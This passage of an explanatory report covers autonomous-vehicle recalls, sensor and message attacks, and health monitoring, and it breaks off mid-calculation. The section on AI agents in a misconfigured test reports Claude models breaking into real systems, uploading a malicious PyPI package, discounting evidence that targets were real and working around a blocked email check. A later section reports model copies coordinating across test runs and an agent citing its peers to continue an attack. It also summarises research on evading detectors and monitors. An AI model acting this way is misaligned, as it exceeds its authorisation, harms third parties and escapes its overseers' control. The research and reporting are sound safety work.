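In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo describes a problem that started in April, when its cars drove past ramp closure signs in six incidents in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

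An invented example shows how these causes can combine. Suppose a car's planner picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 5 for staying close to a swerving lorry and 40 for entering a closed lane. Cones close off the next lane, but the software estimates only a 10 per cent chance that it is closed. The expected penalty for changing lanes is 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the car enters the closed lane. If the software recognised the cones well enough to put the chance at 50 per cent, the expected penalty would be 20 and the car would stay where it was. Engineers could also raise the penalty for closed lanes to 100, but the car might then stay close to the lorry because of one stray cone.

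Waymo's June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All 3,871 affected cars had it by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company still recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that these incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026).

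Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and at the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. Regulators are also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

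These incidents match the name of the eighth kind better than its definition, which refers to behaviour that changes as learned components evolve. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests the software had changed by itself. Wrong priorities are closer to a design flaw, which falls under human error in the list. A software flaw can also be harder to repair than a worn part. A new bearing restores a machine to a known condition, but developers can test an update on only some of the road layouts the cars will encounter.

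### AI agents in a misconfigured test

Human error and unintended actions can also combine in one incident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

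In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at first considered them closer to operational failures. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when given clearer evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by discounting evidence that the systems were real,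 and had pursued the task recklessly.

The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered the company because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but continued in most of the reruns.

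Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it would not have removed the underlying behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

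The event was a cyberattack on the security company and, for Anthropic, an unintended action by an intelligent system after a human error. It therefore belongs to three of the eight kinds, and which of them apply depends on whose system the analyst is assessing.

### Whether accidents count as threat vectors

The argument for counting causes without an attacker as threats is that the operator loses the same function either way, though many security specialists would reserve the word "threat" for something an attacker might do. IATA lists jamming, spoofing, solar storms and signal reflection in one table as possible causes of the same loss of navigation, communication and surveillance. Its recovery steps are also the same for all of them. Pilots cross-check their position and switch to whatever still works, without needing to know the cause first.

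The main objection is that an attacker can adapt and pick the worst moment, so a calculation that works for accidents may fail for attacks. Suppose a drone has two satellite receivers, and each fails independently on one trip in 1,000. Both fail together on one trip in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

A single jammer takes out both, which seems to show that the calculation doesn't apply to attacks.

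But one solar storm can take out both receivers too. During the May 2024 storm, a receiver in Norway lost the signals of several satellites at once, according to STCE's *GNSS impacts from the 10-11 May extreme storm*, and a second receiver beside it would probably have lost them as well. If a shared cause disables both receivers on a fraction q of trips, and each otherwise fails with probability p, the chance of losing both is

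q + (1 − q) × p².

If q is one in 10,000, the drone loses both receivers on about 101 trips in a million, whether the shared cause is a jammer or a storm. The original figure was wrong because it left out shared causes, so the example doesn't show that intent makes a difference.

### What difference intent makes

Intent matters more when the backup works on a different principle. Suppose the drone has a camera instead of a second receiver. The camera can also find the drone's position, and it also fails on one trip in 1,000.

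| Cause | Two satellite receivers | Satellite receiver and camera |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | Both fail on one trip in a million | Both fail on one trip in a million |
| Solar storm | Can disable both | Can disable only the receiver |
| Jammer | Can disable both | Can disable only the receiver |
| Attacker with a jammer and a bright light | Can disable both | Can disable both |

The camera works as a backup in the storm because it and the other device have no physical weakness in common. An attacker can still disable both at once by using a different method on each. Diverse backups therefore make such an attack more difficult and expensive, but the designer can't calculate its likelihood by multiplying the two failure rates.

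An attacker can also choose when a disruption happens. Suppose a drone can cope with a brief loss of GPS at any point in a 20-minute flight except the final minute. A brief outage at a random moment will fall in that minute about one time in 20, but someone with a jammer near the landing site can cause an outage in that minute every time. The May 2024 storm also hit farmers at one of the worst times of the year, but that was chance.

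Governments can negotiate with people who cause interference, or prosecute them, though this doesn't always work. IATA notes that some states keep jamming and spoofing civil aircraft despite requests from the UN's aviation agency. Nobody can prevent a solar storm, but storms don't adapt to defenses, whereas an attacker can change frequency when an airline installs a better receiver.

An agent with no hostile purpose may still adapt to get around a safeguard, so its operator can't assume the safeguard will keep working. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, tried to pay for a phone number to get one, and failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Nobody at Anthropic wanted it to attack PyPI's users, but it worked around the obstacle much as a human attacker would.

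## How an error spreads through a machine and between machines

Attacks and accidents both begin with a local error, but many local errors never affect the operation. Whether one does depends on what is between the sensor and the part that moves the machine. If a car's camera misses a cyclist in one image and finds her in the next, the car drives on as before. At Pendleton, however, a false altitude passed through the landing software and stopped the motors.

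*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that an attack can make a detector fail more than 70 per cent of the time without affecting a car that has complete tracking, planning and control software. The small test cars in the 2026 study lack that protection. Each has one camera, a neural network that picks a point on the road to aim for, and a simple formula that converts the point into a steering angle. When the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track, the cars steered well away from their normal course.

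### The System Error Propagation Graph

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues devised the System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram for tracing an attack through a vehicle. An *attack node* is something the attacker does, such as firing false pulses at a lidar. An *error node* is a wrong result inside the vehicle, such as the detection of a car that isn't there. An *impact node* is a physical consequence, such as hard braking. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow has a condition that the error must meet to pass.

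Most of the conditions concern four attributes of the error:

| Attribute | Weakest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker can't control the error | Targeted but uncertain | Precise and reliable |
| Continuity | Affects a single image or scan | Affects several, with gaps | Affects every one |
| Intensity | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Far larger than ordinary faults |
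| Distance from the vehicle | Too far away to matter | Will matter soon | Close enough to need an immediate response |

The graph also records whether the victim's vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

An error normally has the same attributes as the error that caused it, but some stages change them. An attack that works on fewer than 90 per cent of images has at most medium continuity. Tracking can raise that to high, because a tracker keeps an object on its list through brief gaps in detection. Prediction software, which estimates where other road users will go next, can turn an error at medium distance into one at close distance. Hard braking requires an error at close distance and a moving vehicle.

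Zhang, Luo and colleagues apply these rules to a ghost car that an attacker creates with false laser pulses. On the direct path, the lidar software detects the ghost just ahead of the vehicle, and the planner brakes. This path usually fails because lidar spoofing rarely works at such close range.

The other path starts with a ghost at medium distance that appears to move. The tracker joins the separate detections into one continuous track, the prediction software extends that track into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes for the ghost's predicted position. The attacker never has to create anything at close range. Both paths work only if the software gives the lidar more weight than the camera when it combines their data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge from the literature that the longer path is achievable with existing spoofing methods, but they did not carry out the attack.

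The graph shows whether a path is open, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. If a path has five steps and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds only 33 per cent of the time. Researchers draw the graphs by hand. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated each aspect of correctness as good or nearly so, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty.

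### Stages that stop an error

Sensor fusion can stop an attack on a single sensor, since a camera may still detect a car that an attacker has erased from the lidar data. Fusion can still fail when an attack targets a place or moment in which one sensor dominates the combined result. Researchers tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on detection or localisation against systems that use fusion, so nobody has shown whether it would stop the other 55.

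Ordinary engineering choices can stop an error too. Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, smooths the recorded path of each object before predicting its next movements, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Lou and colleagues' physical attack, which placed objects around a parked car to make another vehicle brake, depends on the system predicting the parked car's movement. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that Apollo wouldn't make that prediction. Earlier researchers had attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Researchers who connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor in the laboratory may therefore be testing a combination that the real system rarely uses.

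### Small errors that grow

Prediction can also magnify errors that look harmless. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed pattern for the bodywork of a car. As another vehicle approaches, its camera captures the pattern from a changing angle, and the patterned car's detected position gradually shifts sideways. The average error grew from 0.12 to 0.29 to 0.52 metres over three successive images.

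A simplified calculation shows why this growth matters. Suppose that two cars in neighbouring lanes have 1.7 metres between their sides. The detected position of one car is 0.5 metres too close and appears to be moving closer at 0.4 metres per second. If the software assumes that this movement will continue for three seconds, the predicted gap is

1.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 metres.

The planner then has to respond to a predicted collision that won't happen. If the error were a constant 0.5 metres, the predicted gap would stay at 1.2 metres and the planner would not need to brake.

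Ju and colleagues ran the altered images through two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. The planners braked hard in 55 per cent of cases with one combination and 62 per cent with the other. When the researchers stopped optimising the pattern for steady growth, the final error on one detector fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. Hard braking fell proportionally more, from 57.5 to 26.7 per cent of cases with one combination and from 65 to 41.7 per cent with the other.

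These rates come from recorded driving scenes in which the patterned car was near the victim's path and the viewing angle changed enough. The researchers selected those scenes, so the rates don't apply to chance encounters on the road. The software relied on cameras alone. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detector, since a pattern made for one detector shifted the position on another by at most 0.13 metres.

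### The pedestrian experiment

Persistence also made the difference in an experiment with simulated pedestrians. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the pedestrians' shirts. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture or two wore half each, lined up so that the halves joined when seen from the car. They stood beside a junction or walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car made a full stop for a stop sign that wasn't there:

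| Shirts | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary camellia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Camellia with hidden pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

One standing pedestrian wearing the pattern misled the driving software but never made the car stop. The software detected a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 times when the pedestrian wore a plain shirt. Two walking pedestrians kept a larger picture in view for longer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think the repeated detections slowed the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

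The evidence that movement matters is fairly good. If walking made no difference, a result as uneven as five stops against none would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence that the hidden pattern matters is much weaker, because a gap as large as five against three would occur by chance about 65 per cent of the time. A red flower without the hidden pattern may therefore be enough.

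The setting also favoured the attack. The researchers had removed the junction's usual stop sign, and the software reported about six stop signs per run there even with no pedestrians. They tested one driving program, the only one of 27 that responded to real stop signs as they required.

### Component tests and system tests

Some of these results suggest that component tests overstate the danger. A detector can fail repeatedly while the car drives normally, and an attack that works on one detector may do almost nothing to another.

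Component tests can also understate the effect of an error. If a car is 1.8 metres wide and its detected position is 0.5 metres too far to one side, the true and detected outlines overlap by 1.3 metres out of a combined width of 2.3 metres, or 57 per cent. A test that accepts any overlap above 50 per cent would count this as a correct detection, but the planners in Ju and colleagues' study braked hard for errors of about this size.

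A failed attack in a complete system is reassuring only about the situation tested. If Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had used only standing pedestrians, they would have recorded no false stops. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list 12 kinds of attack that researchers have hardly explored, and tried out the errors behind three of them on recorded data:

- Changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, so the software stopped predicting its movement.
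- Delaying the lidar data by one second made the fusion software miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
- Shifting the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre produced a false prediction that another car would accelerate towards it.

The researchers inserted these errors directly into the data, so the results show how the software handles them but not whether an attacker could cause them.

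Both readings are therefore right, but about different errors. Tracking and fusion tend to filter out brief, isolated errors, even those that look serious in a component test. Small errors that persist and grow near the vehicle's path can pass through both stages, and tests of single images are poor at finding them. It is unknown how often each outcome occurs, because researchers have tried too few attacks on complete systems, and mostly in simulation.

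### Signed messages with false contents

An error can also spread to other machines. Some vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading so that others can react to traffic their own sensors can't detect. A digital signature on such a message, like one on a route file, confirms who sent it but not that the contents are true. If the owner has tampered with the software, or a spoofer has taken over the satellite receiver, the vehicle will put a valid signature on a false position.

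Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, built a simulation to follow the consequences. They wrote 76 attack profiles in nine groups, including false speeds, replayed messages and ghost vehicles. Each run covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 (20 per cent) were attackers. Another 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. The table gives the results for some of the groups:

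| False information or behaviour | Total collisions | Collisions involving a vehicle acting on an attacked message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speed and forward motion | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| Attacks aimed at safety applications | 60 | 1 |
| All nine groups together | 66 | 7 |

In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h. The car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h. Attackers sent about twice as many messages when flooding as when reporting false speeds, but flooding did not increase collisions.

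Most of the other differences in the table may be due to chance. If collisions were independent random events, the count of 66 without an attack would vary by about √66, or 8, from one run to the next. The 105 collisions with false speeds are far outside that range, while the totals for the other groups are close to it. There were 39 more collisions with false speeds than without an attack, but only 17 of the 105 involved a vehicle acting on an attacked message at the time. The rest of the increase could be due to knock-on effects or chance changes in the traffic. When all nine groups ran together, the attackers were divided among them and far fewer sent false speeds, which probably explains why the total was no higher than without an attack.

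Collision totals also leave out near misses. False vehicle dimensions left the total unchanged at 66, but encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861.

Gaber and colleagues traced one knock-on effect. A stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, which caused an honest vehicle, A, to start moving. A broadcast its real movement, and another honest vehicle, B, accelerated in response, about a second after the false report. Filtering out every false message to B would not have stopped B from accelerating, because A's message was true.

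The simulation is better evidence of how such effects spread than of how often they would happen. It used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary. It also ran with message security off. Signatures wouldn't stop an authorised attacker from lying about its speed, but they could make it harder for one car to pose as many cars.

The researchers also disabled the simulator's safe-speed check for vehicles acting on messages. This check keeps a car slow enough to stop behind the one ahead, much as a real car's radar and automatic brakes are meant to do. The simulated traffic was far more dangerous than real traffic, with 66 collisions even without an attack, or one for every 28 vehicles in an hour.

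### Shared perception

Vehicles can share what their sensors detect as well as their own movements. This lets a car detect a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, but it also lets another vehicle influence how the car perceives its surroundings. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies systems in which vehicles exchange partly processed lidar data. An attacker with valid membership of the network alters the data it shares so that a real car appears up to 0.5 metres from its true position.

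As with the patterned bodywork, later stages magnify the error. In one set of tests, the shifts added up to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, and the prediction software turned this into an error of roughly 3 to 5 metres in the car's future path. The attack works in two directions:

- Shifting a car in the next lane towards the victim made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 simulated cases. On average, it lost about half its speed within a second.
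- Shifting a stopped car out of the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

These simulations are stronger evidence than replayed recordings because the victim reacted to the road as it drove. However, the attacker was the only other vehicle sharing data, so no honest vehicle could contradict it. In separate tests on recorded data, adding one to three honest vehicles weakened the attack only slightly. The attacker also knew the victim's perception model, which is plausible if both vehicles use the same one. The software was academic rather than commercial.

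Existing defences are mostly designed to detect large disagreements. One compares the shared data as a whole, but the attack changes less than 0.3 per cent of the map, so the average hardly changes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao compare the vehicles' data only around objects that could affect the victim's path. Their method detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulated driving scenes and about half in recordings from real roads, while existing methods detected no more than 13 per cent.

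These rates allow a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal checks. At ten checks a second, that would mean one every two seconds for each object checked. The method skips objects on which the shared data agree with the car's own sensors, which should reduce false alarms considerably. A car could also ignore shared data whenever its own sensors are good enough, but it can't easily tell whether something is hidden from them.

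### Teams of AI agents

Software agents exchange messages and work, and one agent's behaviour can influence another's. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack. It also reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

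A team can also fail when every agent does its part correctly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients. But 28 of the 100 had sepsis, so such a program would miss at least half the cases, and the agents had to choose between the two goals.

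The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 points for two less capable models. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How well a model performs alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how well a team will perform on a different task.

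Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from psychology for people's tendency to leave a problem to others in a group. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix the problem when they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This association does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and it was much weaker for the news task.

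Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also do harm. But in the sepsis teams, no agent's task included the safety of the whole program. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

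With that combination, teams on the sepsis task did about as well as a single agent or better. But on the news task, teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. The study covered only Claude models.

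## State of health, and telling an attack from a fault

A machine's state of health is an assessment of how well it and its parts work now and are likely to work soon. Health differs from performance, because a machine can do its whole job while one of its parts has failed. After its first reaction wheel failed, the Kepler telescope kept searching for planets but no longer had a spare. Redundancy can hide poor health. When good sensors outvote a broken lidar, an operator who watches only the flight won't learn that the lidar needs repair.

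In its 2018 paper, The Aerospace Corporation argues that safe operation requires current knowledge of a system's health and its susceptibility to threat vectors. It expects monitoring to reveal attacks as well as malfunctions. Monitoring does reveal some attacks, but detecting an anomaly is easier than identifying its cause.

### Prognosis

Prognosis estimates how health will change, often as a remaining useful life. Suppose a drone's motor must not exceed 90°C. Five flights ago it cruised at 60°C, and it has run 3 degrees hotter on each flight since, so it now reaches 75°C. If the trend continues, the remaining useful life is

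(90 − 75) / 3 = 5 flights.

A second motor that has always run at 75°C is equally hot but has a much better prognosis. The estimate for the first motor depends heavily on how fast it is heating up. If the true rate could be anything from 2 to 5 degrees per flight, it has between three and seven flights left, and a cautious operator would replace it after three. Heavier parcels or hotter weather would also shorten its life, so a prognosis depends on assumptions about how people will use the machine.

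### Methods of assessing health

The simplest method is a fixed limit, or redline. At 75°C the motor is below its 90°C limit, so there is no alarm. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on such limits. Fixed limits need few resources and are easy to understand, but they don't account for operating conditions. For example, 75°C may be normal when a drone climbs with a heavy parcel in summer but a sign of trouble when it cruises in winter.

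Trend monitoring compares the motor with its own past. It reveals a rise of 3 degrees per flight long before the motor reaches 90°C, although the arrival of summer can also cause a rise. A model-based monitor accounts for the weather by calculating the motor's expected temperature from its power and the outside air temperature. If the model predicts 58°C and the sensor reads 75°C, the difference, called the residual, is 17 degrees. Engineers have to write and maintain a model for each part they monitor.

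Software builds a learned baseline by working out what is normal from past records. The Aerospace Corporation's Satellite as a Sensor tool trains on large amounts of telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. After learning a baseline for a range of situations, it flags readings that don't fit and supplies evidence about the cause. On a drone, a learned baseline might include that two opposite motors usually stay within 3 degrees of each other, even if no engineer had written that down. The Aerospace Corporation says that combining data from several spacecraft has added value, but the paper gives no detection rates.

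Nguyen and colleagues provide some rates for other learned methods. They tested five on telemetry from European Space Agency missions, in which specialists had marked the anomalies. The table covers four of the methods on one mission, first with six measurement channels and then with all of them:

| Method | Real alarms, six channels | Anomalies caught, six channels | Real alarms, all channels | Anomalies caught, all channels |
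|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 84% | 1% | 83% | 63% |
| Multiscale convolutional network | 50% | 23% | 62% | 53% |
| ECOD | 60% | 25% | 8% | 43% |
| Elliptic envelope | 0.2% | 46% | 0.7% | 46% |

The two neural networks learned from labeled examples of anomalies, while ECOD and the elliptic envelope are statistical methods that look for unusual values without labels. The graph attention network learns which channels affect each other, which probably explains why it needed all of them to do well. Even with all the channels, it missed more than a third of the anomalies. With the elliptic envelope, engineers would have had to investigate about 145 alarms for each real anomaly. Nguyen and colleagues prepared the data differently for the networks and the statistical methods, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

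An unusual reading does not always mean that something is wrong. According to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026), the same benchmark contains 844 annotated events from two missions, and specialists classified only 148 of them as anomalies. A detector that reported every one of these events as an anomaly would therefore raise 696 false alarms.

Operators can also test a part with a known input. For example, technicians could run the motor on the ground at a set power for one minute and compare how much it warms up with how much a new motor does. Testing is especially useful for backups, which may do nothing measurable in normal operation. Pressing a landing switch by hand before take-off reveals a dead switch that hours of flight data would not. But a test covers only that moment and the inputs the technicians chose, so it would probably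 miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Warn, assess, determine root cause, mitigate

The 2018 paper lists four functions that people and tools must perform once something looks wrong. Suppose a drone's satellite position suddenly differs from its camera-based position by 200 metres.

1. *Warn*: the monitor alerts the operator to the anomaly, and alerts users to any effects on them that the assessment finds.
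2. *Assess*: the operator or a tool works out what else the error could affect, such as nearby drones that use the broadcast position to keep clear.
3. *Determine root cause*: analysts look for the reason, which could be a broken receiver, a signal reflected off a building or a spoofer.
4. *Mitigate*: the drone stops using the satellite position and navigates by camera, or lands if it can't.

Assessment is hard in large systems because an operator may not know who uses a given reading. The Aerospace Corporation's *Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 information sheet, describes a prototype that makes this assessment for weather forecasting. It is meant to predict and identify sensor outages that could harm short-term forecasts, and to resolve conflicts between data sources according to their reliability.

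The functions don't always happen in that order. The drone has to stop using a false position within seconds, while finding the cause may take weeks.

A lasting repair depends on the cause. Replacing a worn-out receiver solves the problem, but a spoofer can mislead a new receiver as easily as the old one. Goebel (2024), in *Cybersecurity in Prognostics and Health Management*, warns that restarting a system may not help if the attack persists. After hackers cut power to 80,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, workers had to go to the substations and restore it by hand. Goebel thinks a fully automated system might have been harder to restore.

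### Baselines that move

Health monitoring reveals an attack only if the machine has a stable baseline, the attack shifts something the monitor measures, and the monitor itself is sound.

The first premise is weakest for systems that change themselves. The Aerospace Corporation expects limits and trends to start failing as autonomous systems alter their behaviour or compensate for internal failures, sometimes wrongly. If one motor weakens and the flight controller gives the others more power, the drone stays on course, and a monitor that checks only the course misses the fault. A software update can suddenly shift many measurements, which would cause false alarms if the baseline stayed the same.

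Operators can let the baseline follow the machine, but then it may follow a fault or an attack too. Suppose that after each flight the monitor moves its expected motor temperature 10 per cent of the way towards the latest reading. If the motor gets 0.5 degrees hotter on every flight, the gap between reading and baseline settles at

0.5 / 0.1 = 5 degrees.

After 40 flights the motor would be 20 degrees hotter than at the start, but the baseline would have risen by about 15 degrees, so the gap between them would be only about 5 degrees. An alarm set at 10 degrees above the baseline would never go off. A gradual spoofing attack exploits the same effect in a drone's state estimate.

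The old redline helps here because it doesn't adapt. If the motor started at 60°C, it would reach the 90°C limit after 60 flights. Operators can also keep a copy of the original baseline and require their approval for any change to the working one. Excluding flagged readings helps against sudden changes, but slow drift that triggers no alarm still shifts the baseline.

### Attacks that leave the measurements normal

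An attack may not change anything the health monitor measures. The drone with the tampered route has normal readings until it hits the crane. Copying its camera footage may not affect its flight. Other attacks change the readings, but not enough to reach the alarm threshold.

A second monitor that works differently can catch some attacks that evade the first. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) pairs a conventional detector, which uses equations describing the machine, with one based on TimesFM, a Google model trained on billions of data points from many fields. TimesFM forecasts the next reading from earlier ones, without such equations. The paper then calculates false readings that would distort the operator's estimate of the machine's state as much as possible without alerting the conventional detector. In simulations of a weight on a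 spring and a 14-node electricity grid, the TimesFM detector caught these attacks.

They also tried an attacker who could query the TimesFM detector and adjust the attack to evade both detectors. On the spring with a single sensor, the error the attacker could cause fell by a factor of 91, from 0.637 to 0.007. This is encouraging, but it comes from ten simulated trials in which the attacker had only 20 rounds to refine the attack. The researchers consider the test preliminary, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

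### Attacks on the monitor

Goebel points out that health monitoring can make a machine easier to attack, because it adds sensors, processors and network connections. An attacker who controls the monitor can hide damage or cause it. At Iran's Natanz plant, Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges while displaying false output to the engineers, who had no sign that anything was wrong and would probably have blamed the damage on human error.

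In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of an industrial plant in the Middle East. The malware could stop these controllers from shutting the plant down in dangerous conditions. Operators noticed only because some controllers accidentally went into a fail-safe mode and stopped the processes they protected. Prognosis is vulnerable too, and Goebel cites work by Mode and Hoque in which attacks caused serious errors in learned models' estimates of remaining useful life. Such errors can lead operators to ground a sound machine or keep a worn one in service.

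Spacecraft operators are especially exposed to false health reports because they can't inspect the machine. In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) simulated a small satellite with a compromised component from one supplier. The component sent false data that appeared to come from the star tracker, the sensor that works out which way a satellite is pointing. The ground software accepted the messages because they had the right format and timing. According to the paper, such a component could also fake the status flags operators rely on, to hide that the real sensor was off.

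False reports also make the root cause harder to find. In *SpyChain* (2025), another satellite simulation, Vanlyssel and colleagues found that fake diagnostic messages could hide real anomalies, point to the wrong component or make an attack look like a software bug. They recommend authenticating telemetry and verifying components' software and origin, but small satellites have little spare power or computing capacity for such checks. Authentication, like a signature on a vehicle's message, also wouldn't reveal false contents.

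### Independent monitors and physical cross-checks

One way to address these problems is to separate monitoring tools from the system they monitor. The Aerospace Corporation wants assessment tools to have their own access controls and encryption so that they can operate independently of the system they assess. It does not say whether an outside body should run them.

*Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) reports an early flight test of the idea. In October 2014, the team flew a small research drone carrying a separate security computer, the Sentinel, in the US state of Georgia. They simulated attacks on the drone's satellite navigation, flight plan and camera mount, and the Sentinel's protections worked against them. The same team developed the attacks and the defence, so the flights show that such a monitor is feasible but not how it would perform against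 an unfamiliar attack.

A separate computer gives little protection if it relies entirely on the same falsified sensor data. It needs a second physical measurement for comparison, one that the attacker would also have to falsify. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a collection of drone flight data, uses such comparisons to sort errors in the state estimate into four categories. For example, analysts can identify an error in external position by comparing GPS with camera-based motion, speed, motor commands and the combined estimate. This helps locate the error but doesn't show whether anyone caused it.

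Cross-checks can also limit the damage before anyone knows the cause. In simulations by Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), some spoofing patterns made drones crash, and an independent source of heading helped prevent the crashes. But according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), small drones typically lack the extra sensors for thorough cross-checks. They have to rely on simple checks of the satellite signal, which a sophisticated spoofer can evade. Cross-checking also fails if the attacker disturbs both of the sensors being compared.

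### Comparison across a fleet

Operators with many machines can compare them. If one drone's motor runs hot while 50 similar drones on similar routes have normal temperatures, a worn part is likely. If every drone in one district reports a position error at the same moment, the errors probably share an external cause.

Comparing one machine with the rest of its fleet is less useful when many machines have the same problem, as with the drifting salinity sensors on the Argo ocean floats. A malicious update that reached every drone at once could likewise shift the whole fleet's baseline.

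Telling an attack from a fault also requires shared data. Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that US government auditors found the FAA lacks continuous monitoring for jamming that threatens aviation communications. Without that monitoring, an operator with one drone in an area may be unable to find out whether other aircraft have the same problem.

### The probability that an anomaly is an attack

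Even a good test for attacks gives many false accusations if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 anomaly in 100 is an attack and the rest are faults, counting natural disturbances as faults. A test flags 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of faults. Out of 10,000 anomalies, 100 are attacks and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 faults. The probability that a flagged anomaly is an attack is

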